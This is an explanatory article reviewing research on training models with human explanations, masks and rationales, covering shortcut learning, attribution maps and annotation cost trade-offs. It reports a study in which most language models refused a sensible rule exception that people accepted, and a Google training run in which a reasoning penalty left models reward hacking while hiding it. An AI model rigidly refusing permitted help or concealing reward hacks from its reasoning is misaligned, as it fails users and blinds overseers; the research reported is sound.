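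In expert fields, a model may not know enough to give the right reason. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) tested four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. All four classified English film reviews almost perfectly, but the best F1 for checking claims about climate change was only 0.45. Larger models would probably do better. People also found the climate task hard, and the three annotators often highlighted different words.

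Subjective judgements are a promising case for human explanations because the aim is to match what people think. In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025) asked 303 people when they would make an exception to a rule. In one scenario, a friend asks you to buy flour for a birthday cake but to pay no more than $10, and the flour costs $10.01. Of the participants who saw this version, 92.3% said they would buy it. Most of the language models tested nearly always refused.

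Asking GPT-4o mini to reason step by step barely brought its refusal rates closer to people's. Across ten scenarios with six versions each, the average difference fell from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points. Training on human responses worked much better. The table shows the average difference from people's refusal rates for two other models; lower is better.

| Training data for each scenario | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
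|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| 303 yes-or-no decisions | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Decisions with written reasons | 15.9 (50 responses) | 21.9 (303 responses) |

GPT-4o did better with 50 responses that included reasons than with 303 that didn't, although the two results cover slightly different sets of scenarios. The reasons could be as short as "It's only a penny more". Gemini trained on the same number of responses with and without reasons, and adding them made the match slightly worse.

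Training with reasons also carried over to new situations. When each model was trained on one scenario and tested on others, the difference was 23.6 points for GPT-4o and 15.8 for Gemini, well below the figures without training. DiSorbo and colleagues did not test reasons that a model had written to fit the human decisions. If those worked as well, a company would need to collect only people's decisions, not their explanations. The participants were members of the public in the United States, and the researchers note that professionals might follow policies more closely. A company that wants its own specialists' judgement would therefore have to collect their decisions.

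## Why can a model's explanations improve while its accuracy does not?

Training on explanations often changes a model's explanations much more than its accuracy. When Carton and colleagues trained BERT on rationales, the words it picked matched the ones people had marked much more closely, but it classified texts slightly worse. On X-rays, Viviano and colleagues saw performance rise while the model's explanation maps moved away from the boxes radiologists had drawn. It is hard to tell why from such data, because nobody knows for certain which features a model relies on. Dembinsky and colleagues therefore built images in which they decided where the real evidence and the shortcut were.

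### Clothes pasted onto photographs

Each image shows one of ten kinds of clothing, pasted at a random place onto a small photograph, and the model has to name the clothing. In the clean version, the photograph is unrelated to the answer. The other versions each add one shortcut: a coloured square in the top left corner, a background whose subject is correlated with the kind of clothing (for example, shirts appear mostly on pictures of ships), or a tint over the whole image. The shortcut matches the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the 20,000 training images. It matches just as often in one set of test images, but in another the researchers assigned it at random, so it matches only 10% of the time.

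They trained a ResNet from scratch and a ViT pretrained on everyday photographs, using four methods from Ying and colleagues. Two of the methods use rationale-based augmentation. One trains the model on the clothing alone, and the other trains it to be unsure when the clothing is covered. The remaining two add an explanation loss, which in one method penalises attribution outside the mask and in the other rewards a close match between the attribution map and the mask.

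On the images with random shortcuts, augmentation raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average, and the explanation losses raised it by at most 1.6. But the explanation losses had a much larger effect on the maps, raising the share of attribution that fell on the clothing by up to 14 points on average.

Most of the gain in accuracy came from training on the clothing alone, and it was clearest when the shortcut was a square or a strongly correlated background. Training the model to be unsure when the clothing was missing rarely helped. No method made much difference on the clean images, because there was no shortcut to correct. The ViT started out more accurate, so it had less room to improve.

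Dembinsky and colleagues also tested which features the models had learned to use by showing them either the clothing on a plain background or the shortcut, a square, by itself. The ResNet trained only on labels did better with the square than with the clothing, even when the square had matched the label in only half of the training images. Training on the clothing alone was a more reliable way to shift the ResNet towards using the clothing than either explanation loss.

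These gains are best cases, because the researchers picked the best of five values of λ on the same test images that they used to measure the gain. (An appendix mentions tuning on validation images instead, but the descriptions of the results all refer to the test images.)

Picking the best of five results can also make a method look better by chance. If a useless method's results varied by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of five would average about 1.2 points above the baseline. Luck probably added less than that here, since the researchers chose λ the same way for the clean images and found almost no gain. Picking the best result favoured every method, so the comparison between augmentation and explanation losses is more trustworthy than the size of either gain.

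### Much better maps, slightly better accuracy

The breast ultrasound experiments by Hundal and colleagues supported the same conclusion, and their method, CAMAL, had similar effects on photographs of 37 breeds of cats and dogs and 102 kinds of flowers. The table gives averages over six networks. Overlap means the same as in the ultrasound experiments. The regions from CLIP are rough guesses made without human masks.

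| Training | Overlap, pets | Accuracy, pets | Overlap, flowers | Accuracy, flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 8% | 83.3% | 6% | 93.6% |
| Regions from CLIP | 4% | 84.3% | 10% | 94.7% |
| Human-checked masks | 73% | 85.7% | 73% | 95.2% |

(In the separate runs that compared masks with CLIP's regions, masks gave 85.7% and 94.9%.)

Masks made the overlap many times larger on every network, but the change in accuracy ranged from −2.6 to +12.0 points across the 18 combinations of network and dataset. The largest fall was for a ViT on the pets dataset, where overlap rose from 8% to 80% while accuracy fell from 86.6% to 84.0%. The ViT's accuracy varied enough between runs that this fall may be due to chance. Masks also improved the maps of programs that learned to play four simple shooting games, but did not reliably improve the programs' scores.

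As with the ultrasound images, CLIP's regions did much better than their overlap would suggest, coming within 0.2 points of the masks on flowers.

### When agreement with people predicts accuracy

Ying and colleagues got better results from an explanation loss than Dembinsky and colleagues did. Their clearest test used questions about computer-drawn scenes, with exact masks of the relevant objects. They changed the mix of question types for the out-of-distribution test. In the table, agreement is the correlation between how the map and the human explanation rank the objects.

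| Training | In-distribution accuracy | Out-of-distribution accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 71.4% | 36.8% | 0.29 |
| Also on random subsets of objects | 71.7% | 39.1% | 0.17 |
| Also on the marked objects alone | 71.9% | 40.9% | 0.16 |
| Reward for matching the mask | 72.0% | 41.6% | 0.37 |
| All four methods (VisFIS) | 72.8% | 43.8% | 0.23 |

Rewarding a match between map and mask raised out-of-distribution accuracy by 4.8 points, so this kind of training can change what a model does. The two studies' results may differ because of the inputs. This model received a list of objects found by another network, with one score for each object, whereas a network that takes pixels as input has many more ways to alter its map. The studies also tested different kinds of change between training and test data.

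VisFIS, which combines all four methods, was the most accurate, yet its maps matched human judgement less closely than those of the label-only baseline. Human judgement still mattered, since VisFIS scored only 33.3% out of distribution when it used random masks. With a stronger model already trained on many pictures and questions, the gain from VisFIS shrank to 1.1 points.

Across all the models trained on these scenes, average agreement with people hardly predicted accuracy (correlation 0.14 ± 0.19). Ying and colleagues then sorted 4 million individual predictions by fidelity. When the map had high fidelity, the answer was right about 90% of the time if the map agreed with people as closely as possible, and about 12.5% of the time if it agreed as little as possible. For low-fidelity maps, agreement had essentially no relationship with accuracy.

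This is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that raising agreement would make more answers right. Some questions may be easy for a model, which would explain why it both looks in the right place and answers correctly. The maps also didn't help forecast how well a model would do on new data. In-distribution accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.863 with out-of-distribution accuracy, and adding plausibility and fidelity to the forecast gave 0.861.

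### The map changes but the model doesn't

A version of the two-input model shows how a perfect map can accompany complete reliance on a shortcut. Let the true feature x₁ and the shortcut x₂ both equal the label y in training, which is 1 or −1. Suppose the model computes the score

0.2x₁ + (3x₂ − x₂³)/2

The signed score is 1.2 on every training example, so all the answers are right. Each feature's attribution is the gradient with respect to that feature. For x₁ it is 0.2, and for x₂ it is (3 − 3x₂²)/2, which is zero when x₂ is 1 or −1. The map therefore puts all the attribution on x₁, the true feature, and a gradient penalty on x₂ is zero however large λ is. But if the shortcut x₂ reverses, the signed score becomes 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, and every answer is wrong.

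Removing one input at a time shows the problem. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the signed score by 0.2, while setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 1.

A milder form of this probably happened to the clothing classifiers. Dembinsky and colleagues trained them with gradient maps and then examined them with six kinds of map. The improvement was clear in the three kinds based on gradients and weaker in the other three, which are made by hiding parts of the image and recording how the output changes. Even the smallest values of λ changed the maps, and larger values had little further effect.

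They also tested fidelity by erasing pixels in order of their scores, once from the highest down and once from the lowest up. If a map is faithful, the prediction should change much sooner in the first case. In the ResNet trained with the strongest corner square and all four methods together, accuracy on the random-shortcut images rose, reliance on the square fell, and the maps shifted onto the clothing, but fidelity got worse. The researchers' explanation is that the model still relied on the square to some extent, and the new maps understated this. The label-only model's maps could be more faithful because they highlighted the square that model was using.

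Language models can show a similar pattern in their written reasoning. A reward hack scores well in training without doing the task as intended. In a small training run at Google, a penalty for such hacks accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent during training, but signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions track the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

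In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about constant, so the penalty was probably what suppressed them. Dragan and Popa (2026) use the run in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* to illustrate why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The run didn't use human explanations, but a model trained on people's approval of its stated reasons could learn the same habit.

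### The shortcut is inside the mask

A tint over the whole image also colours the clothing. When Dembinsky and colleagues cut out the clothing and trained on it alone, the cut-outs kept the tint, and the gains were weaker and less consistent than with the corner square. A map that lies entirely on a shirt can't show whether the model uses the shirt's shape or its colour. The direction of the X-ray beam posed the same problem in the pneumonia task.

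A more careful outline would not help here, but someone who knew about the tint could change it at random in every training image without using masks.

### People mark too little, or mark different things

Carton and colleagues found rationales that left out a sentence the model needed, such as the one naming the real owner of a film company. A model that matches such a rationale perfectly has learned to ignore useful evidence.

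People also choose different evidence for the same answer. In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) collected labels and highlighted words from 744 people in six groups, defined by age (younger or older) and ethnicity (Black, Latino or white). One person from each group read each text. The researchers compared highlights only for the 522 of 1,243 texts that all six people had given the same label.

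One question was where you would find people standing in a line outside. People who agree on the answer "bus depot" might mark "people standing", "a line outside" or both. If an annotator marks the first phrase and a model relies on the second, an explanation loss will penalise the model for a reasonable choice.

Young Black annotators' highlights matched other people's least in the two sets of reviews, and white annotators' highlights matched other people's best on average. Each group had only one reader per text, so the study doesn't show whether two people from the same group would disagree as much. Attribution maps from 16 language models trained only on labels generally matched the highlights of older or white annotators best. Training on one group's rationales may therefore raise the plausibility of a model's explanations for that group and lower it for others.

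Jakobsen and colleagues also found that larger models usually predicted labels better but matched human highlights less. They compared the highlights with maps meant to show which words each model relied on. Agreement fell significantly on all three datasets with attention-based maps, but with another kind of map it fell significantly on one dataset and rose on another. The maps may be less faithful for larger models, which could explain some of the fall, but the results still suggest that a model can become more accurate without relying on the words that people would choose.

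### Useful evidence lies outside the mask

In the clothing images, the background was irrelevant or misleading, so training could safely discourage its use. But backgrounds in real images can contain useful evidence. For example, tight outlines of the lungs made X-ray models worse at finding disease.

Ying and colleagues saw a large loss of this kind when they tested an earlier method that trains a model to give any answer except the right one when the marked objects are missing. On computer-drawn scenes with exact masks, the method lowered out-of-distribution accuracy by only 1.4 points. On photographs where people had unblurred the parts that mattered, out-of-distribution accuracy fell from 28.8% to 18.0%. In-distribution accuracy also fell by 5 points, so giving up a shortcut doesn't fully explain the loss.

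The cause was not isolated, but one likely reason is that the right answer is often still a good guess without the marked objects. If asked what colour a banana is, "yellow" is the best guess even when the banana is hidden. People may also have left useful objects blurred because they could already answer the question. In these cases, training the model to rule out the right answer when the marked objects are hidden teaches it something false.

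Even an exact mask may cover more of the image than the model needs. CAMAL rewards high attribution over the whole animal, but the face might be enough to identify a breed. Hundal and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about this and side with those who want a model to consider the whole object, because relying on one part may fail when that part is hidden. Their test photographs came from the same collections as the training photographs, so the experiment couldn't show whether wider attention helps when part of the animal is hidden.

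### Are better maps worth having anyway?

One response is that accuracy isn't the only goal. Hundal and colleagues argue that better maps can help people understand a model's decisions and judge when to trust them, but warn that they could also make a wrong or biased system look trustworthy. Which happens depends on what people use the maps for.

Training a model's explanation maps to look plausible can make them less informative, because an implausible map can reveal a real fault. Suppose a radiologist uses the maps to catch a pneumonia model's mistakes. The model gets 20 of 100 films wrong, and its map lies outside the lungs on 15 of those films and on 5 of the other 80. Rechecking the 20 films with maps outside the lungs would uncover 15 of the 20 mistakes. If training then moves every map onto the lungs without changing the model's answers, the radiologist can no longer use the maps to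 decide which films to recheck.

The results from Ying and colleagues suggest that maps can help people find a model's errors if the maps have high fidelity, since agreement with people then separated right answers from wrong ones. There is some evidence that CAMAL improves fidelity. When Hundal and colleagues erased pixels from the highest score down, the CAMAL model's confidence fell faster than the label-only model's (the area under the curve was 13.6% smaller). When they restored pixels in the same order, its confidence recovered faster (the area was 6.4% larger). But they didn't test whether people who saw these maps caught more mistakes, and Chapagai and colleagues found that maps added little to a model's own confidence as a way of finding errors.

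A doctor may instead want to know where the lesion is, for example to plan a biopsy. The map is then a second prediction, which a developer can score against masks. It can be useful even if the model reached its diagnosis in some other way, though a program trained to outline lesions would do this more directly. The doctor would need to know that the outline shows a location and not the reason for the diagnosis.

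A developer who uses a map to explain a model's output needs to test it with a measure that training didn't optimise. After training on gradient maps, for example, the developer can cover parts of the image and measure how much the output changes. In the clothing experiment, this kind of test showed smaller improvements than the gradient maps did.

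## What do explanations cost, and would more labels be a better buy?

Even when explanations raise accuracy, annotators might have raised it more by spending the same hours labelling more examples. The comparison depends mostly on k, the time it takes to label and explain an item divided by the time it takes to only label it. If a label takes one minute and a label with an explanation takes two, k is 2.

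### How long does an explanation take?

Zaidan and colleagues timed two researchers and two paid students as they annotated film reviews. Each labelled 50 reviews, highlighted the reasons in another 50 whose labels they already knew, and did both jobs for a third 50. Joshi and colleagues gave crowd workers the same three jobs with 200 short extracts from film reviews. In *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016), McDonnell, Lease and colleagues had crowd workers judge whether web pages were relevant to a search and, in one version of the task, paste in two or three sentences from the page to support each answer. Tao and Shokri used Amazon's prices for labelling an image and for drawing a box on it.

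| Task | Label only | Label and explanation | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, three of the annotators | 37 to 104 seconds | 70 to 250 seconds | 1.6 to 2.4 |
| Film reviews, fourth annotator | 28 seconds | 124 seconds | 4.5 |
| Short extracts from film reviews | 141 seconds | 263 seconds | 1.87 |
| Relevance of web pages, experienced workers | 27 seconds | 29 seconds | 1.07 |
| Images, Amazon's prices | 1.2 cents | 4.8 cents | 4 |

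(Zaidan and colleagues gave the times for explained reviews per kilobyte of text, so the figures here are estimates for a review of average length.)

The ratio is often below 2 because the two jobs overlap. An annotator has to read a review and notice some reasons to decide whether it is positive, so highlighting those reasons mostly adds the time to mark them. Each of the four film-review annotators was faster doing both jobs at once than doing them separately, by 4% to 38%. Metzner and colleagues also recommend collecting the label and the rationale together. But the crowd workers with the short extracts took slightly longer to do both jobs at once (263 seconds) than separately (251 seconds). Short extracts take little time to read, so combining the jobs saves less reading time.

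The fourth film-review annotator has a high ratio mainly because they labelled so quickly. Including highlighting, they took half as long as the slowest annotator, whose ratio was 2.4. A high k can therefore result from fast labelling rather than slow explaining.

Surprisingly, labelling a short extract took longer than labelling a whole review, perhaps because the workers were inexperienced. The 178 workers shared about 1,800 tasks, or about ten each, so many were probably still learning the instructions.

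Workers on the web-page task became much faster with experience. The times of 27 and 29 seconds are for workers who completed at least 20 tasks. They were 8% of the workers but made about half of the judgements. Even they were slow at first, and they sped up more gradually when they had to paste in an excerpt. Copying one passage is also less work than highlighting the five to eleven phrases that the film-review annotators marked on average.

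The time and money needed also depend on how much people have to mark. Zaidan and colleagues told their annotators not to go back over a paragraph looking for more reasons. For *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) wanted complete rationales for testing models, so they paid people to mark all the evidence. In film reviews, this raised the marked share of the text from about 7% to 19%, and each review took five minutes. Medical professionals took 31 minutes to mark the evidence in each clinical trial report, at an average cost of $13 per report. The researchers didn't time labelling alone, so these figures don't give a value of k.

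The time it takes people to give explanations is easy to underestimate. For a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, DeYoung and colleagues paid $1.50 per document and found that the work took 21 minutes on average. That is about $4.30 an hour, a rate they say they did not intend.

Medical masks now cost considerably more. Claru's job listing *Medical Image Segmentation Annotator* (2026) offers $55 to $100 an hour for drawing them. According to the listing, outlining organs takes minutes on a simple chest X-ray but can take 30 to 45 minutes on an abdominal CT scan with several structures. One such CT scan would therefore cost $27.50 to $75 in pay alone. If a specialist could label the scan in five minutes and then spent 40 minutes outlining it, k would be 9. Drawing a rough box instead would bring k much closer to 1.

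### Better labels as a side effect

Asking for an excerpt also made the crowd workers' judgements of web pages more accurate. A single worker agreed with experts 65% of the time without an excerpt and 80% with one. Combining five workers' answers raised agreement to 86% without excerpts and 92% with them. McDonnell and colleagues suggest that people think more carefully when they have to justify an answer, and that inventing a plausible excerpt for a random answer takes as much effort as doing the task properly. Careless workers may also have avoided the version with excerpts.

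Combining three answers with excerpts gave nearly 90% accuracy, better than combining five without. At the experienced workers' speeds, the three answers take 87 seconds of work and the five take 135, so the excerpts saved time even without training a model on them. They also helped identify bad answers. When the researchers discarded answers whose excerpts had little in common with other workers' excerpts, the accuracy of the combined answers rose from 92% to 96%.

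This benefit depends on the labels being unreliable to begin with. The film-review annotators agreed with the official labels 92% to 97% of the time, which leaves much less to improve.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a budget covers 1,000 labelled items. If an explained item costs twice as much as a labelled one (k = 2), the same budget covers only 500 explained items, so explanations are the better buy only if those 500 give higher accuracy than the 1,000 labelled ones. In general, explanations are the better buy only if they match the accuracy of labels alone with fewer than 1/k as many items.

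The film reviews are nearly a direct test, because k was about 2 for most annotators. The table gives the annotation time for each training set, measured in labels, assuming that explaining a review doubles the time spent on it.

| Reviews labelled | Of which explained | Cost in labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0 | 800 | 86.9% |
| 800 | 400 | 1,200 | 89.2% |
| 800 | 800 | 1,600 | 89.3% |
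| 1,600 | 0 | 1,600 | 88.5% |
| 1,600 | 800 | 2,400 | 91.7% |
| 1,600 | 1,600 | 3,200 | 92.2% |

Explaining 800 reviews gave 89.3% accuracy, and spending the same time labelling 1,600 gave 88.5%. The difference is one or two of the 200 test reviews, so this is nearly a tie. The annotator with a k of 4.5 would have explained only about 360 reviews in that time.

Explaining half of the reviews looks like a better buy. It gave 89.2% accuracy for the price of 1,200 labels, which was more than 1,600 labels gave. The advantage may grow as each extra label adds less accuracy. Doubling the labels from 800 to 1,600 added 1.6 points. If that rate continued, 2,400 labels would give about 89.4%, while 1,600 labels with 800 explanations gave 91.7% for the same cost.

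However, one of the researchers highlighted the reviews used in training, and the timings come from other people. Automatic highlights also did about as well on these reviews, so paying a person wasn't necessarily the cheapest way to get the gain. The labels were free because they came from the reviewers' film ratings. When labels are free, no finite k describes the trade-off, and the comparison is between paying for explanations and collecting more data.

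Explanations did worse in Metzner and colleagues' study of pathology reports. With one model, highlighted passages added about a sixth as much accuracy as the same number of extra labelled reports, and with the other, about half as much. If gains grow in proportion to the amount collected, a highlighted passage is worth buying only if it costs less than that fraction of the cost of a new labelled report.

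### When the saving shrinks as the dataset grows

Tao and Shokri argue that explanations are cost-effective because they reduce the number of images needed by a factor of 3 to 10, while a box costs only three times as much as a label. But an explained image needs both a label and a box, so it costs four times as much as an image with only a label (k = 4), and a threefold reduction in images doesn't cover the extra cost.

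Their results for drawings of foxes and cats show where the balance between explanations and more labels changes. The table gives estimates, interpolated between the sizes they tested, of how many labelled drawings would match each explained set.

| Explained drawings | Accuracy | Labelled drawings needed | Cost with explanations | Cost with labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 75.0% | 500 | $2.40 | $6.00 |
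| 100 | 79.9% | 770 | $4.80 | $9.20 |
| 300 | 84.8% | 1,125 | $14.40 | $13.50 |
| 500 | 87.4% | 1,420 | $24.00 | $17.00 |

Explanations were clearly cheaper than more labels for the two smallest sets and more expensive for the largest. This fits the credit-assignment argument, since a model with enough labelled drawings can learn without explanations that the head is what matters.

In the other set of drawings, which showed triangles pointing up or down, explanations kept a slight advantage. For example, $2.40 bought either 50 explained triangles, which gave 83.9% accuracy, or 200 labelled ones, which gave 82.7%. These comparisons are rough because the label-only results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of up to 17.5 points.

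The bird photographs are a more realistic test, but the comparison is incomplete. Training on 30 photographs with the beak marked gave 77.7% accuracy, compared with 68.4% for 60 unmarked ones. At a k of 4, the fair comparison would be with 120 unmarked photographs, which Tao and Shokri did not test. The assumed cost of a box may also be too low here, because an annotator has to know that the beak distinguishes the two species.

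### Two days of labels or two days of explanations

Joshi and colleagues compared labels and explanations for equal amounts of time. They began with 1,000 labelled extracts from film reviews and considered three ways to spend extra time: labelling new extracts, explaining extracts that already had labels, or labelling and explaining new ones. They used the measured times to calculate how many items each time budget would cover, then built training sets of those sizes without anyone actually working for 48 hours.

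On reviews from unseen datasets, the researchers found that 30 minutes of explaining did about as well on average as 24 hours of either kind of work on new extracts. By that measure, 16 explanations would be about as useful as 615 labels. They conclude that explanations are better for small budgets and new labelled items for large ones.

For the rewritten film reviews, the table again shows how often a model classified both versions correctly, with the number of added items in brackets. Without extra annotation, the rate was 71.8%.

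| Extra time | New labels | Explanations only | New labels with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 68.2% (4) | 73.8% (5) | 65.0% (2) |
| 30 minutes | 68.7% (13) | 72.2% (16) | 65.2% (7) |
| 5 hours | 71.6% (128) | 72.4% (163) | 74.5% (68) |
| 24 hours | 71.6% (615) | 73.4% (783) | 70.7% (328) |
| 48 hours | 77.1% (1,229) | 73.4% (1,556) | 78.7% (657) |

The first row shows how noisy the experiment was. Adding two explained extracts to a training set of 1,000 appears to have lowered the rate by almost 7 points, but two examples are very unlikely to have had that much effect. Each figure is an average of only three runs, and the standard deviation was often between 5 and 10 points. The apparent benefit of 16 explanations could easily be due to chance too.

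Joshi and colleagues suggest that the early drops may also have occurred because their new annotators labelled differently from the original ones. But they say they took the added items from the existing dataset, so it isn't clear that the new annotators' labels were used in training.

At 48 hours, new labels beat explanations alone by 3.7 points, only slightly more than the standard error of the difference. The result for explanations is also doubtful. The budget covered 1,556 explanations, but the plan was to explain the original extracts, of which there were only 1,000. The reported explanation figures for 24 and 48 hours are identical, including their standard deviations, so the 48-hour result may not come from a separate experiment.

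The most useful comparison is between the two kinds of new items at 48 hours, where the runs varied least. With a k of 1.87, explanations break even if explained items score as well as labelled ones with 53% as many items. The 657 explained extracts scored 78.7% and the 1,229 labelled ones scored 77.1%, a difference of about one and a half standard errors. Explanations at least broke even in this test, but three runs are too few to show that they did better.

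### Explaining only some of the items

Explaining only a small share of the data keeps the added cost low. If an explanation costs r times as much as a label, and annotators label every item but explain only a share p, the average cost per item is 1 + pr times the cost of a label. For boxes that cost three times as much as a label, that multiple is 4 if annotators explain every image and 1.03 if they explain 1% of them. At 1%, almost any real gain would justify the annotators' time.

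The film review results suggest that explaining a fraction of the training examples can be enough. Explaining 200 reviews significantly improved accuracy for training sets of up to 1,200. Once 800 reviews had explanations, explaining more made no detectable difference. Zaidan and colleagues got much the same results when they kept a random part of the highlights in every review as when they kept all the highlights in some reviews. They suspect that a "lazy annotator" who marks only the most obvious phrases would give more benefit for the time spent than a thorough one, because obvious phrases are quick to find and may help the model most.

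Joshi and colleagues compared ways of choosing which extracts to explain. One method picked extracts at random, and another picked those on which a model trained only on labels was least confident. A third picked extracts where even the highest scores in that model's attribution map were low. The table shows average accuracy on the three unseen sets of reviews. Accuracy was 90.9% when no extracts were explained and 94.0% when all of them were.

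| Share explained | Random | Least confident | Lowest attribution scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92.4% | 92.5% | 94.4% |
| 15% | 89.0% | 88.2% | 93.5% |
| 50% | 90.6% | 77.7% | 92.3% |

Explaining the right 5% of cases worked as well as explaining all of them, but accuracy fell as the share rose to 50%. The researchers call this counterintuitive and do not explain it. Picking the cases where the model's confidence was lowest, a common way to choose what to label, gave very unstable results at 50%. On the artificial sentences that tested single skills, only the full set of explanations beat the label-only baseline. A developer therefore can't assume that 5% will be enough for another task.

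Another option is to explain only the rarest class. Tao and Shokri tested this on sets of drawings in which one class made up 10%. With 500 drawings of foxes and cats, explaining the 50 from the rare class cost 30% more than labels alone. Accuracy on pictures showing only the distinguishing shapes was 73.1% with labels only, 79.0% with the rare class explained and 81.1% with everything explained. With 1,000 drawings, neither kind of explanation helped. With 50 triangles, explaining only the rare class gave a fifth of the gain from explaining them all.

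Boxes cost less to draw than exact outlines, and they also help. Rao and colleagues found that their method still worked when the boxes were too coarse or when only 1% of the training images had them. They also trained on photographs of birds in which every land bird appeared against a land background and every water bird against water, then tested on photographs in which either kind could appear against either background. A small number of boxes was enough to improve test accuracy.

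### Masks and reasons from models

A model can draw the masks for almost nothing, but its masks may not show what matters for the task. In *From Attribution to Action*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested masks from SAM, a general-purpose model that outlines objects and regions in images. They trained classifiers on four sets of photographs, with an explanation loss that pulled the attribution map towards a mask. They also tested two alternatives to SAM, using the brightness of each pixel as the mask and training a second network to produce one.

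| Mask | VOC2007 | LabelMe | Caltech101 | SUN09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.61% | 80.31% | 99.95% | 81.76% |
| SAM | 85.51% | 77.66% | 99.80% | 79.70% |
| Pixel brightness | 86.90% | 78.79% | 99.86% | 80.13% |
| Second network | 86.91% | 80.23% | 99.98% | 82.54% |

Hong and colleagues write that the masks from SAM improved performance, but on all four datasets accuracy was lower with those masks than with no mask. Pixel brightness, which contains no information about which object matters, gave higher accuracy than SAM on all four. In one of their examples, SAM outlined the surroundings of some dogs instead of the dogs.

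The second network learns to find a region that makes the classifier confident when given only that region and unconfident when given only the rest. When the researchers trained on one dataset and tested on another, this method beat ordinary training in 8 of 12 combinations, and the average gain across all 12 was 1.3 points. But the network gets no information about what a person would consider relevant. If a classifier relies on a hospital marker, the marker is the region that makes it confident, so the explanation loss would reinforce that reliance.

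Hossain and colleagues got better results with masks that a program generated from a person's prompt, such as "lungs". A short instruction may be the part of a human explanation most worth paying for.

Language models can also write explanations. *Threading the Needle* (2025) notes that human explanations cost far more to collect than labels, but it also lists weaknesses in model-written ones. They work less well without a few human labels to help select them. The model also writes each explanation after seeing the label, so it may invent a justification for an implausible label.

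### Engineering time and cheaper remedies

The break-even rule leaves out the cost of making the method work. An engineer has to add the explanation loss or the altered inputs, tune the extra settings and check that the model has changed. If this takes two weeks at $100 an hour, it costs $8,000. That would buy about 670,000 image labels at 1.2 cents each, but only 100 hours of labeling by a specialist who charges $80 an hour. Fixed costs therefore count most heavily against explanations when labels are cheap. In the fox-and-cat experiment, explanations saved at most a few dollars, so the fixed costs would outweigh any saving.

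Other remedies need engineering time but no annotators. A hospital can rebalance its training data using records it already has, as Zech and colleagues did. Balanced data seemed to help more than masks in the enlarged-heart task. A better pretrained model can also help more than explanations, as it did in Beckmann and Risse's gaze experiments.

More labels are not always available. Tao and Shokri point out that a rare disease may produce few new patients each year, and that a factory has few examples of defects in a new product. The choice is then between explanations and these other remedies, whatever the value of k.

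Buying more labels from the same source is also a mistake when every item contains the same shortcut, as in the two-input model. The developer could instead buy labels from a source where the shortcut fails, such as a second hospital.
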